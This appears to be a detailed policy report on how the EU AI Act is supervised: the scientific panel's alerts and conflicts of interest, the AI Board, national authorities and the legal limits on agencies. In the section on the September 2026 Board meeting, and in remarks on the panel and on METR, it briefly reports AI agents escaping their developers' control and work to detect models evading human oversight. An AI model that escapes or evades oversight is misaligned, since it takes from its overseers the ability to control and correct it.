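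At least 31 members must then vote for the alert. The Commission's 2024 draft required a qualified majority, which is harder to reach. In its *EU Scientific Panel Feedback* (2024), the Future of Life Institute objected that this was unnecessary, because an alert does not automatically change a model's legal status, and could lead to deadlock. The final regulation requires only a simple majority. Even so, 31 votes may be hard to collect quickly from part-time experts in different countries, and abstaining or not replying has the same effect as voting no.

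The panel submits the alert through a secure online interface. The AI Office then has two weeks from the day the alert is complete to decide whether to use its powers to request information, evaluate the model or require corrective measures. It can ask for more information at any time before it decides. If the Office received an alert on 1 March but asked for further test results, which the panel supplied on 20 March, the deadline would move from 15 March to 3 April. The regulation does not limit how often the Office can ask for more information.

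If the Office goes ahead, it must first inform the AI Board. The secretariat then consults the chair and appoints a rapporteur and two contributors from the panel to advise the Commission on the measures. There is no deadline for finishing the investigation, so it can take a very long time even if the Office quickly decides to open it after an alert.

The Office may also decline to act on an alert. Article 90 provides that the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert, and the panel regulation requires the Office to close any alert on which it decides not to act. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 163* is worded more strongly, stating that alerts "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations". But recitals explain the purpose of an EU law and cannot override its articles. The panel could cite this one to argue that the Office should normally investigate, but the recital does not require the Office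 to do so.

The regulation does not require the Office to explain why it closed an alert, even though an alert is the panel's most serious step. The Office does have to give written reasons when it refuses to obtain documents for the panel or to lend an expert to a national authority. The panel has no right of appeal, but nothing prevents it from issuing a new alert with better evidence.

The public might never hear about an alert or the decision that follows. The Future of Life Institute wanted the secretariat to publish alerts, with the names of the model and provider removed, and the AI Office to publish a summary of each decision. The Commission adopted neither proposal. The secretariat must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations unless doing so would reveal business secrets or harm the EU's strategic interests, but the list of documents to publish does not mention alerts. If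 the panel wanted public attention, it might do better to put its concerns in an opinion, although the secretariat would handle publication and the AI Office is half of the secretariat.

### Obtaining information from a provider

The three experts in the example could test the model only from the outside. They might also want to see the company's own safety tests, which the panel can obtain only through the Commission, under Article 91(3).

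A rapporteur must make a request for information, and at least a third of the members, or 20 on a full panel, must authorise it. The rapporteur must show that the panel could not do its work without the information and that the request covers no more than necessary. The AI Office then has two weeks to assess the request, taking trade secrets into account, and can pause this period by asking for more details. If it agrees, it may prepare a decision for the Commission, which sends the request to the provider. The Office regularly reports the panel's requests and its own decisions on them to the AI Board, so the member states will find out if it keeps refusing.

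Only the rapporteur and the contributors can see the documents, and only for a limited time. The rapporteur must first promise to use them only for the stated purpose and describe how the experts will keep them safe. The Office can still withhold the documents if it foresees a security or confidentiality risk.

These restrictions protect companies' secrets, but they make it harder to use the documents in an alert. Members can decide to prepare an alert, but the Commission appoints the rapporteur in consultation with the chair, so it has some control over who can ask for evidence. When the alert comes to a vote, at most three members will have read the documents. The other 57 will have to rely on what their colleagues can tell them without breaking confidentiality.

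### Who sits on the panel

The first 60 members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an Irish researcher at the University of Cambridge, as chair, and Nicolas Moës, a Belgian AI policy specialist, as vice-chair. According to the European Commission, most members work in academia, while others come from independent research, civil society or organisations linked to the public sector.

The panel regulation requires one to three nationals from each EU country and from each of Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, which belong to the European Economic Area (EEA). The Commission can leave a country out if no suitable candidate applies or if including one would leave gaps in the panel's expertise. Nationals of these 30 countries must hold at least four fifths of the seats, or 48 out of 60. The Commission must also aim for gender balance and, when two candidates are equally qualified, choose the one from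 the underrepresented gender.

Kai Zenner, an adviser to a German member of the European Parliament, thinks the nationality rules put the panel's expertise at risk. Zenner (2025) writes in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* that the Commission needed the member states' approval for the panel regulation, and that they used this leverage to get national quotas. He doubts that countries as small as Malta or Cyprus can each supply an expert fully prepared to deal with the most advanced AI. In his experience, earlier European expert groups were made up of generalists who were close to public administration but far from the technology, and their results were mixed. He wanted the Commission to use the exception freely and choose people who had tested advanced models while working outside the companies that build them, including researchers in their twenties and thirties.

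The Future of Life Institute mostly wanted more technical expertise on the panel, but it also supported the nationality rules. It argued that a minimum of one member per country gives fair representation, while the maximum stops a few countries from dominating. By its count, the minimum left 29 seats for the best remaining candidates of any nationality, subject to the other limits. It also wanted Europeans to have the decisive say on alerts. The four-fifths rule ensures this, because at most 12 members can come from elsewhere, and they would need 31 votes.

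Quotas may also make the panel's advice more acceptable to governments. A national regulator could more easily defend an unpopular investigation if the experts behind it came from every member state. But this added legitimacy matters little if the experts lack the knowledge to spot a dangerous model.

The official list meets every numerical requirement:

| Nationality | Countries | Seats |
|---|---|---|
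| EU, three members each | Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain, Sweden | 21 |
| EU, two members each | Austria, Czechia, Finland, Lithuania, Netherlands, Romania | 12 |
| EU, one member each | The other 14 member states | 14 |
| EEA countries outside the EU | Iceland, Norway (none from Liechtenstein) | 2 |
| Other countries | Canada, United Kingdom and United States (two each); Australia, China, Egypt, Switzerland and Ukraine (one each) | 11 |

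Zenner's worst fears do not seem to have come true. The list includes Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, and several people whose job is to test advanced models. ELLIS (2026), a European network of machine-learning researchers, counts ten of its researchers among the members. The nationals of smaller countries may be equally strong, since nationality is not a measure of expertise.

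The upper limits may have constrained the Commission more than the minimum did. It appointed 11 experts from outside the EEA, one below the maximum of 12, and seven EU countries reached the maximum of three each. Without knowing who else applied, outsiders cannot tell whether the limits excluded better candidates.

The quotas apply to members' nationality, not where they work, so the Commission had much more freedom than Zenner's argument suggests. Of the three Italians, only Walter Quattrociocchi lives and works in Italy, according to Key4biz's *I nuovi esperti UE per governare l'AI*. The other two work at Oxford and Cambridge. The University of Cambridge lists five panel members, including the chair, who belong or used to belong to its Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. They fill Irish, Italian, Spanish, Austrian and Finnish seats. A panel with members from 37 countries can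 draw heavily on a few research communities, and national quotas do little to prevent members from sharing assumptions about AI risk.

### Ties to AI companies

Members must be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. During their term, they may not work for a provider or have a contract with one. Past employment by a provider does not disqualify anyone, so Miles Brundage, who worked at OpenAI until 2024, could join.

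The exact scope of the ban is less clear. The European Commission's call for experts ruled out any contract with a provider, while the panel regulation rules out only ties "which could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity". Some qualification may be necessary, because the AI Act's definition of a provider includes any body that develops an AI system and puts it into service under its own name, even free of charge. Read literally, this could cover a university that runs its own chatbot and exclude all its professors. But the qualification could also let the Commission excuse a small consulting contract with a model developer.

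Applicants had to complete a declaration of interests covering jobs, consultancy, advisory roles and research funding from the past five years. They also had to declare patents, relevant interests of their spouse, parents and children, and current investments above €10,000 or 5% of the votes in any one company. The Commission publishes the members' declarations with their biographies. Members must update their declarations when their circumstances change.

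The Commission decides whether a declared interest amounts to a conflict. If so, it can reject the candidate or impose restrictions, such as excluding the member from certain meetings or votes. Such exclusions could make it harder to pass an alert. If ten members were excluded from a vote about a particular company, the alert would still need 31 votes from the remaining 50.

The hardest cases involve organisations that test models for the companies that develop them. Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research and Adam Gleave co-founded FAR.AI, both of which have tested models for developers. Hjalmar Wijk has worked at METR, another evaluator that developers have given access to their models. The ban on contracts applies to the individual expert, so it does not clearly cover someone whose employer has the contract. The declaration form does cover research support that an applicant's organisation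 has received, which should at least reveal many of these ties.

Zenner accepts such links because the best specialists often have some contact with industry, including contracts to test models. He thinks they are tolerable if enough members have no such ties and the panel as a whole is impartial. This is reasonable, because people who have never had close access to an advanced model may not know what to ask about it. But an evaluator that depends on a developer for access to its next model has a reason to avoid offending that developer, even if it receives no payment. The Commission should therefore at least keep members from leading work on a developer that their own organisation tests.

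An evaluator may also work for the Commission. The Irish Times (2026) reported that the Commission had quietly hired METR and other outside specialists to help its regulators detect signs that models could evade human oversight. A panel member from such an organisation would advise the AI Office while the Commission was paying their employer. The ban on contracts with providers does not cover this. If the Commission appoints a member personally to evaluate a model, it must check whether this could compromise their current work for the panel and, if so, give the panel work to someone else.

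The ban does not cover advocacy groups either. Moës has been executive director of The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the organisation joined an open letter in November 2026 urging EU leaders to enforce the rules on advanced models in full. Experts on AI regulation usually have opinions about it, and the declaration form requires them to disclose positions they have defended. However, a company facing an alert could cite such a campaign to question the panel's impartiality.

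### Alessandro Abate's two roles

Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, appears to be both a member of the panel and a senior adviser to the Office it advises. The European Commission's page still listed him among the panel's 60 members in November 2026. The University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office* announced his other role, supporting the Office's scientific assessment of general-purpose models. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* also named him as Lead Scientific Adviser in August 2026. *EU AI Policy Initiatives*, a set of slides from January 2026, shows the post as part of the AI Office.

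None of these sources explains how he combines the roles, or whether he has stepped back from the panel's work. The Commission may not have updated the list, but it still had 60 names, so no one had taken his place.

The ban on ties to providers does not cover work for the AI Office. The more relevant rule, in Article 68, bars panel members from taking instructions from anyone in carrying out their tasks, but an adviser inside the Office would normally follow its priorities. If the panel sent an alert, Abate could vote on it as an independent expert and then help the Office decide whether to act on it. One vote in 60 will rarely change the result, but the overlap weakens the panel's claim to be a check on the Office. He could avoid the problem by leaving the panel, or at least taking no part in its alerts and requests for documents.

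### How far the panel depends on the AI Office

The other 59 members also depend on the AI Office and the rest of the Commission for much of what they do. The Commission selects the members, decides whether to renew their terms, and appoints the rapporteurs after consulting the chair. The secretariat proposes the rules of procedure and has to agree to the final version. It also manages conflicts of interest and organises hearings. Because experts are paid only for work the Office requests, they have a financial reason to put its questions before their own.

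The panel regulation lets the Commission dismiss members who resign or breach the rules on independence and confidentiality. The call for experts also lets it dismiss members who can no longer contribute effectively to the panel's discussions. Governments and companies often use similar wording to remove people who miss meetings, but the Commission could also use it to put pressure on a difficult member. The regulation is the binding law, so a member dismissed only on the call's additional ground would have a good argument for challenging the decision in court.

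Some of this dependence has practical reasons. Sixty part-time experts need someone to arrange meetings, protect confidential files and stop members from working on companies in which they have an interest. A separate secretariat would cost more and might have less access to the Office's cases. The members have jobs elsewhere, so few of them need the Commission's money. The Office cannot prevent a majority of 31 members from issuing an alert, but it has much more control over the evidence and staff support they would need to write a convincing one.

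### The first months of work

The panel held its second regular meeting on 23 November 2026, in Brussels and online. Members met in person for the first time, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The panel had earlier held a special meeting on 9 October about loss-of-control incidents and contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic.

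In the morning, the Office described its first enforcement actions and the priorities for which it needed scientific advice. Members could suggest other topics for discussion with the Office. In the afternoon, they discussed the scope of their initial work in five areas:

- evaluations;
- cyber risk;
- harmful manipulation and socio-technical risks;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks;
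- loss of control.

All but the first correspond to the main systemic risks that signatories of the Code of Practice must assess, so the panel's early agenda closely follows the Office's enforcement needs. This makes the panel's advice more likely to be useful, but leaves it less time for risks the Office has not thought of, where independent experts could add the most.

The panel has also begun building ties with the other advisory bodies. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Moës met the Advisory Forum on 16 November. Two days later, Ó hÉigeartaigh told the member states' representatives on the AI Board about the panel's work, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026). Those contacts could help if the panel issues an alert, because the Office must inform the Board before acting on it.

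There was no public sign of a qualified alert by late November 2026. Neither the Commission's account of the 23 November meeting nor Uuk's newsletter the next day mentions one. This is only weak evidence that the panel had not raised one, since the Office does not have to announce an alert or its decision to close one. The panel may have had little reason to use the formal procedure so far, because the Office was already investigating the incidents that worried its members and had included their questions.

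## The AI Board, national authorities and the influence of member states

The governments of the EU's 27 member states have the most influence over AI supervision when the EU writes the rules, and much less when the AI Office applies them to a company. Their representatives on the AI Board can advise on a case but cannot stop it. In a separate committee, governments vote on the Commission's implementing acts and can block them. National regulators cannot enforce the rules on general-purpose models, but they supervise most of the AI systems that other companies build on those models.

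### How the AI Board works

Each member state appoints one representative to the Board for three years and can renew the appointment once, according to the European Commission's *Article 65*. The representative needs enough authority to coordinate the country's regulators. Anyone who belongs to a public body can qualify, according to a recital in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 66*. A government can therefore send an official from the ministry that promotes its AI industry, although its regulators have to be independent. The European Data Protection Board, by contrast, consists mainly of the heads of independent regulators. It can also settle some disputes between them with binding decisions, which the AI Board cannot do.

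The AI Office attends the Board's meetings but has no vote. As the secretariat, it convenes the Board at the chair's request and prepares the agenda. It must follow the Board's rules of procedure, which the member states adopt by a two-thirds majority (18 of 27). If governments felt the Office was keeping difficult subjects off the agenda, they could use those rules to change this.

In 2026 the Board's chair rotated with the six-month presidency of the Council of the EU, where national ministers meet. Cyprus chaired the March and June meetings and Ireland the one in November. On 18 November the Board endorsed new rules of procedure, under which it will elect a chair for two years. The European Commission expects the new rules to apply from the next meeting, in early March 2027. The longer term will give the chair more time to learn how the Office works and to follow up on a slow investigation.

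The European Data Protection Supervisor, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein attend the Board's meetings as observers. Moldova also became an observer in June 2026, according to Digital Watch's *EU AI Board reviews AI Act implementation and tech sovereignty agenda*. The Board can invite other authorities or experts to discuss particular issues.

The AI Act requires the Board to have two standing sub-groups. One brings together the market surveillance authorities, the national regulators that enforce the Act against AI systems. The other is for notifying authorities, which approve and monitor the organisations that test high-risk systems before they go on sale. The Board can add others, and has done so for technical standards and for the overlap between the Act and the rules on medical devices.

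### The Board's role in cases about AI models

The Board's job is to "advise and assist" the Commission and the member states, and RGPD's *Article 66 Tasks of the Board* mentions advice on enforcing the rules for general-purpose models. Article 66 also lets the Board give the Commission opinions on qualified alerts and issue recommendations without being asked. The Board helps assess whether a code of practice is adequate. In individual cases, the Office must consult the Board only before evaluating a model. The Board only receives information about action on qualified alerts, the scientific panel's requests for documents and, where appropriate, fines.

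The Board cannot block any of these steps, so the Office could go ahead with an evaluation even if all 27 representatives objected. The Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk or accept a provider's commitments without consulting the Board.

Still, the Office cannot safely skip the consultation. The EU courts can annul a decision if the institution that made it skipped a legally required consultation. A provider unwilling to give access to its model could challenge the Commission's decision on that ground.

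Consulting the Board could also take time. It met ten times between September 2024 and November 2026, roughly once every three months, according to the European Commission. If the Office wanted to evaluate a dangerous model in December 2026, it would have to ask for an extra meeting, consult the representatives in writing or wait until March. The Act does not specify how the Office should consult the Board, so a written consultation with a short deadline may be enough.

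The Board has most clearly influenced model supervision through the Code of Practice, which it and the Commission approved as adequate on 1 August 2025. Without the Board's support, companies would have had less reason to trust that following the Code would protect them from enforcement.

Most of the Board's other published work has little to do with particular models. The documents it has endorsed include a similar assessment of a code on labelling AI-generated content, answers to common questions about medical devices, and three papers on technical standards. None concerns a named provider. The Board also spends much of its time promoting AI. In November 2026 it heard from the Commission's special envoy for industrial AI and discussed the testing of autonomous vehicles on public roads. In March it had discussed how to align national AI strategies, according to the European Commission's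 *Seventh AI Board meeting* (2026).

### The September 2026 session on AI incidents

The Board met on 17 September 2026, after a summer in which several AI agents escaped their developers' control. Before the meeting, the Greek news site Reporter.gr, relaying a POLITICO report, wrote that the draft agenda included a Commission technical briefing on recent AI incidents. One diplomat expected the discussion of global cooperation to focus on work in the G7, the G20 and the United Nations.

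According to the law firm TLT's summary of the meeting (2026), the representatives discussed enforcement priorities, the capabilities of the most advanced models, AI safety and coordination between member states. The Commission also updated them on the new transparency rules and its plan for cybersecurity and AI.

These accounts do not make clear which incidents the Commission covered or what the governments asked it to do, and they mention no vote, formal opinion or recommendation. The Office had already sent its first requests for information to providers in August, which it could do without consulting the Board. The meeting therefore seems to have informed governments about the incidents without giving them any control over the response.

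The Board discussed incidents again on 18 November, in a review that also covered AI capabilities and the automation of AI research. Before a meeting of EU leaders in Dublin that month, Estonia and Finland called for "EU-level arrangements for responding to serious AI incidents", according to Arab News' *EU leaders to hold first ever talks on AI in Dublin*.

### Where governments can block the Commission

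Governments have more power over the detailed rules that the Commission adopts as implementing acts. Article 98 of the AI Act sets up a committee, with a representative of each member state, to vote on these rules. A Commission official chairs the committee but does not vote.

The committee decides by qualified majority, the rule that the Council uses for most EU laws. A proposal needs the support of at least 55% of the member states, or 15 of 27, and they must represent at least 65% of the EU's population. The same threshold applies to a vote against a proposal. Many votes could therefore end without a qualified majority on either side. The EU's general regulation on such committees, Regulation 182/2011, covers each outcome:

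| Result of the vote | Example | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified majority in favour | 20 states with 70% of the population vote for | It must adopt the act |
| No qualified majority, and fewer than 14 states against | 14 states vote for, 8 against and 5 abstain | It may adopt the act, except in certain fields |
| No qualified majority, but at least 14 states against | 14 smaller states with 30% of the population vote against | It may not adopt the act, but can amend it or appeal |
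| Qualified majority against | 16 states with 66% of the population vote against | It may not adopt the act, but can amend it or appeal |

The exceptions in the second row include financial services and the protection of people's health or safety. In those fields, the Commission also has to amend the act or appeal if it does not get a qualified majority in favour.

An appeal goes to a second committee of member states, usually with more senior representatives, which can stop the implementing act only if a qualified majority votes against it. Governments can therefore delay an act fairly easily, but blocking it permanently takes at least 15 of them, representing 65% of the EU's population. The Commission usually prefers to negotiate because it needs the same governments to help apply the rules.

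Large countries have more weight in this committee than on the Board, where Malta's vote counts as much as Germany's under the rules of procedure. In the committee, Germany, France, Italy and Spain can together prevent a qualified majority in favour, because they have more than half of the EU's population. But they would need many more allies to block an act for good.

According to Zenner, governments have already used this influence to secure the nationality quotas on the scientific panel. By approving the 2026 regulation on evaluations, they also agreed to give the AI Office one of its strongest tools, access to a model's weights. The committee has no say over when the Office uses that access, or over any individual request for information, evaluation or fine.

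### Which AI systems the AI Office supervises

National governments also agreed to give the AI Office more responsibility for AI systems. The Council approved the AI Omnibus on 29 June 2026, about two weeks after the European Parliament did, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Keeping Pace with the AI Act* (2026). The new division of work began on 2 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*.

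The European Commission's *Article 75* now makes the Office exclusively responsible for two kinds of AI system. The first is a system built on the provider's own model or on one developed by another company in the same corporate group, so a company cannot choose its regulator by having one subsidiary train a model and another sell the chatbot. The second is a system that is part of a very large online platform or search engine, whoever made the model. The EU's Digital Services Act applies these categories to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

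For systems built on a model from the same company or group, the Omnibus leaves several sensitive areas to national authorities:

- products that already fall under EU safety laws, such as medical devices and toys;
- critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supply;
- certain systems provided by police forces, border authorities and financial institutions;
- systems used in the administration of justice.

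These exceptions do not apply to systems in very large platforms and search engines. How the line works in practice is easiest to see from three cases:

| Case | Who supervises the system's provider | Who supervises the model's provider |
|---|---|---|
| A model developer's own chatbot | AI Office | AI Office |
| A bank's credit-scoring tool, built on another company's model | National financial supervisor | AI Office |
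| An AI assistant inside a very large social network | AI Office | AI Office |

In the first case, the Office can examine the model and the chatbot together. It supervises the users of a system, whom the Act calls deployers, only if they are also the system's provider or belong to the provider's group. If a hospital uses the chatbot to answer patients' questions, for example, the national authority still supervises whether the hospital meets its own duties under the Act.

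A bank that builds a credit-scoring tool on another company's model is the provider of the tool but not of the model, so the Office has no exclusive responsibility for the tool. The Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, and Article 74(6) assigns high-risk systems for financial services to the authority that already supervises the bank. That authority would normally supervise the tool even if the bank had trained its own general-purpose model. But if the bank used that model for a chatbot that only helped customers find a branch, the exception for financial services would probably not apply and the Office would supervise the chatbot.

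In the third case, the supervisor depends on the social network's size. If the network had 60 million monthly users in the EU, the Office would supervise its assistant even if the network rented the model from another company. If it had 10 million, the Office would supervise the assistant only if the network or another company in its group had developed the model. Otherwise, the network's national authority would supervise it.

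### How national authorities can call on the Commission

A national authority may find that a problem in an AI system comes from the underlying model. Suppose the bank's financial supervisor suspects that the credit-scoring tool treats some applicants unfairly, but the bank knows too little about the model to explain why. If the supervisor has made every appropriate effort to get the information it needs about the model and still cannot finish its investigation, it can ask the AI Office for help under Article 75(3).

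The Office must then supply the relevant information within 30 days. It decides what is relevant, and the supervisor has to keep the information confidential. The supervisor can use what it receives to decide whether the bank has complied, but it gains no power over the company that made the model.

If the model itself needs testing or changing, a market surveillance authority can ask the Commission under Article 88(2) to use its powers over the model's provider, where this is necessary and proportionate to help the authority do its job. The Commission could, for example, request documents from the provider or evaluate the model. Article 88(2) does not oblige the Commission to agree, give reasons or reply by a deadline.

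National authorities have stronger rights when they suspect a breach involving an AI system that the Office supervises. In their request, they must name the company, describe the facts and give good reasons for their suspicion. The Office must take "utmost account" of the request and, if it decides not to act, give its reasons within the four-month time limit. If it opens a case, it must also report major developments to the authority's country. Authorities cannot expect a reasoned answer when their concern is about the model behind a system such as a chatbot.

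The Office also depends on national authorities. They must assist it with inspections in their countries, and it needs their help to get access to a public authority's data or AI system. When a serious incident involves a high-risk system that the Office supervises, the provider reports it directly to the Office, which passes the relevant information to the authority in the provider's country.

Under Article 69, national authorities that call on the scientific panel may have to pay for the experts' advice. The panel could still help a small regulator investigate a complex system without hiring its own specialists, but the regulator would be competing with the Office and 26 other countries for the same 60 part-time experts.

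### National designations

Member states had to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025, but 16 had still not fully complied by November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia had designated no authority, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Ευρώπη* (2026), a Greek article based on reporting by POLITICO. The other ten had made only provisional decisions that still needed formal approval. The Commission confirmed the figures, which leave 11 countries with final designations.

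Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, asked the European Commission to take formal action against the countries that had missed the deadline. The Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* confirms that the Commission may open an infringement procedure, which can reach the EU's Court of Justice. These procedures are usually slow, and a government can often end one by designating an authority before the court rules.

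A designation does not show whether an authority has enough staff to do its work. The AI Act requires member states to report to the Commission every two years on their authorities' money and staff, but there seems to be no public count of how many authorities are adequately staffed. The number of countries with final designations is therefore an upper limit on the number with fully working authorities.

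Arrangements can be complicated even in a country that acted early. Ireland named 15 authorities, including its central bank, data protection regulator and media regulator, according to Mondaq's *Ireland Adopts Distributed Model For AI Oversight*. The government also planned a National AI Office to coordinate them and give them access to technical experts. Using existing regulators lets a bank or hospital deal with officials who know its sector, but each regulator also needs to understand AI or be able to consult someone who does.

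Ireland's planned office raises the same question of independence as the AI Office in Brussels. It would sit inside the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment, which also supports industry. An Irish parliamentary committee recommended giving it enough independence, expertise and resources to prevent conflicts between these roles, according to Mondaq's *Oireachtas Joint Committee On Artificial Intelligence Publishes 85 Recommendations*. In April 2026, the Commission still listed the enterprise minister as Ireland's single point of contact, who links national authorities with the rest of the EU.

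The lack of national authorities in some countries weakens the supervision of AI systems more than the supervision of models. The AI Office can demand documents from a model developer or fine it without help from Austria or Hungary. But if an employer in one of those countries uses an unlawful AI system made by a local firm, there may be no authority with the power to stop it. A country without a designated single point of contact also lacks the official channel for asking the Office to investigate a chatbot.

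## The case for keeping supervision inside the Commission

The EU gave the European Commission sole power over providers of advanced AI models, rather than leaving them to national regulators or creating a separate agency. The Commission's 2024 decision describes the AI Office as part of the foundations of a "single governance system" for AI. Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *A Robust Governance for the AI Act*, call this a centralised design, which gives the Commission the most control over both policy and enforcement. They would prefer a hybrid, in which a Commission department works with one or more arm's-length agencies. Others defend the present arrangement, though several do so only for now.

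### One enforcer instead of 27

The main argument against national supervision comes from data protection. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the authority in the country where a company has its main EU base normally leads cases about its cross-border activities. Many large American technology companies have that base in Ireland, so the Irish authority leads many of the most important cases. If it works slowly or reads the law leniently, this affects people in the other 26 countries too. Christoph writes that fragmentation among national authorities has slowed GDPR enforcement, and that some have faced criticism for inconsistent decisions and a lack of resources. The same rule would probably have put several leading model developers under Irish supervision.

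Data-protection law has a partial remedy in the European Data Protection Board's binding decisions, which Novelli and colleagues consider critical in cases about big technology companies based in Ireland. The AI Board does not need a similar power for AI models because there is only one enforcer.

However, an EU agency would also be a single enforcer. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) already supervises credit rating agencies directly, and the new Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) will do the same for 40 financial groups, according to Bruegel's *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (2026). The GDPR's record is therefore a good reason to supervise models at EU level, but not to prefer the Commission over an agency.

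The benefit also doesn't extend to AI systems that national authorities supervise. Novelli and colleagues worry that some countries will interpret the Act's limits on remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition, differently, and that a government could use the technology against legitimate protest. Governments have nevertheless defended their regulators' role. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *Can EU plans to centralize AI law enforcement endure pushback* that Italy, Germany and others wanted to limit the new powers the AI Omnibus would give the Commission and to exclude sensitive areas. The final law contains several such exceptions.

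### The competition-law model

The Commission has for decades used its competition powers under the EU treaties to investigate and fine companies such as Microsoft, Intel and Google. Its officials know how to demand documents, protect trade secrets, hear a company's defence and write a decision that can withstand a court challenge. The procedure for AI models borrows much from competition cases, including preliminary findings, access to the file and binding commitments.

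Keeping several powers in one institution can also help it use them together. Greens/EFA's *Better Oversee Big Tech and Enforce Platforms Laws in the EU* (2022), a study of the EU's two main laws on digital platforms, recommended that the Commission make the most of the overlap between its competition powers and its new regulatory powers. A developer that also runs a search engine and sells cloud services could face cases under several laws, and one institution can coordinate those cases more easily.

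But the people with this experience mostly work in the Commission's competition department, while the AI Office belongs to DG CONNECT. Christoph points out that the team enforcing the Digital Services Act (DSA) could draw on years of competition work and a larger staff than the AI Office has. Bruegel considers the link with competition policy a strong reason to keep the Digital Markets Act (DMA) in the Commission, but gives other reasons for keeping the AI Act there.

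The subject matter also differs, since competition officials mainly study markets, contracts and internal emails, while a case about systemic risk may depend on whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. Palumbo (2025) notes in *Systemic Risk Management and the Constitutional Limits of Delegating Political Discretion* that the Commission's earlier supervisory work of this kind concerned harms that are easier to quantify. Competition cases can also be slow. The Commission opened its Google Shopping case in 2010, imposed a fine in 2017 and won the final appeal in 2024. An AI model that caused concern at the start of such a case would be obsolete long before the final ruling.

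### Starting without a new institution

The EU established its Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) on 26 June 2024, about five weeks before the AI Act entered into force. Bruegel expects AMLA to need roughly four years to become fully operational. On the same timetable, an agency created by the AI Act would become fully operational in mid-2028, two years after the Commission gained its enforcement powers. The Commission was able to set up the AI Office in early 2024 with staff it already had. This comparison slightly overstates the delay, since agencies can begin some work before they are fully operational and take over experts from the Commission, as the European Chemicals Agency did.

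Bruegel itself argues for waiting, mainly because the law is changing quickly. The Commission's 2021 proposal contained no rules on general-purpose models. The Parliament and the member states added them after the release of ChatGPT, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the Act before all of it applied. Officials who handle cases learn which rules do not work and can tell the colleagues who draft the next amendment. Bruegel thinks losing this expertise would currently do more harm than an independent agency would do good, but it expects that to change as the rules settle.

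This argument supports only a temporary role for the Commission. Greens/EFA likewise accepted the Commission as enforcer of the platform laws only as a short-term choice, to avoid losing time. The AI Act requires an assessment in 2029 of how enforcement is organised and whether the EU needs an agency. An agency created that year might not be fully working until 2033. Supporters of the Commission could again argue that a new body would take too long, an objection that applies whenever an agency is proposed. But by then the AI Office's trained staff could move to the agency together, which should make the change less disruptive.

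Having the same institution write, enforce and evaluate a law also creates conflicts of interest. CERRE's *EU Regulation and Institutions for Digital Competitiveness* (2025) warns that the Commission may be biased when it assesses its own legislation, and recommends separate teams for legislation, enforcement, evaluation and industrial strategy. The Commission could separate these teams without creating an agency, though strict separation would weaken the exchange of expertise that Bruegel wants to protect.

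### Political responsibility for a grave decision

Withdrawing a widely used model could disrupt hospitals, software companies and public services across the EU, and could start a dispute with the developer's home government. Experts can estimate the danger of leaving the model available, but they have no special authority to decide how much disruption Europeans should accept to avoid that danger. On this view, the decision belongs to commissioners, who answer to an elected parliament.

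The fear of unaccountable experts has a long history in EU law. European Law Blog's *The legal limits to ‘agencification’ in the EU?* (2014) quotes an adviser to the Court of Justice on the danger that agencies become "uncontrollable centres of arbitrary power". *Limited Politicisation* argues that some politics can strengthen economic regulation, for example when stakeholders take part in the process or lawmakers revise the rules periodically. However, the article is about independent regulators, and an agency could hold public consultations too. The article therefore supports open procedures more than it supports decisions by commissioners, who also have to consider trade and industrial policy.

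### The Meroni doctrine

The legal version of this argument dates from 1958. The High Authority, which ran the European Coal and Steel Community and was a forerunner of the Commission, had let outside bodies manage a financial scheme for scrap metal. Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged this in court and won. The Court of Justice ruled that an institution may delegate only "clearly defined executive powers", which it must supervise and which judges must be able to review. It may not hand over discretion so wide that the other body ends up making economic policy, because that would transfer a responsibility the treaties had assigned to particular institutions.

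*Eroding Meroni* (Simoncini, 2025) explains that the Court added a further limit in the 1981 *Romano* case, ruling that an administrative body could not adopt "acts having the force of law". Neither limit affects the AI Office, because it is part of the Commission, but both would matter if the EU moved the Commission's powers over AI models to an agency with its own legal personality.

The Court relaxed the doctrine in 2014, in a case about short selling. Short sellers sell shares they do not own, hoping to profit when the price falls, and this can make a financial crisis worse. In 2012 the EU gave ESMA the power to restrict or ban the practice in an emergency. The United Kingdom asked the Court to annul this power, arguing partly that it gave an agency too much political discretion. Advocate General Niilo Jääskinen also advised the judges to annul it, but mainly because he thought it went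 beyond harmonising the internal market (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Advocate General’s Opinion in Case C-270/12 United Kingdom v Council & Parliament*, 2013).

The judges upheld the power. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-270/12 United Kingdom v Parliament and Council* (2014) lists the conditions that persuaded them:

- ESMA could act only against a threat to financial markets or financial stability with cross-border implications.
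- National authorities must have failed to act, or their measures must have proved inadequate.
- ESMA had to consider whether its measure would address the threat, and avoid disproportionate harm to the markets.
- It had to consult the European Systemic Risk Board and notify the national authorities concerned.
- It had to review each measure at least every three months.

An agency may use some discretion if the law sets objective criteria, the task needs technical expertise and the courts can review the result. The Court also set *Romano* aside because the treaties now expressly allow agencies to adopt acts of general application.

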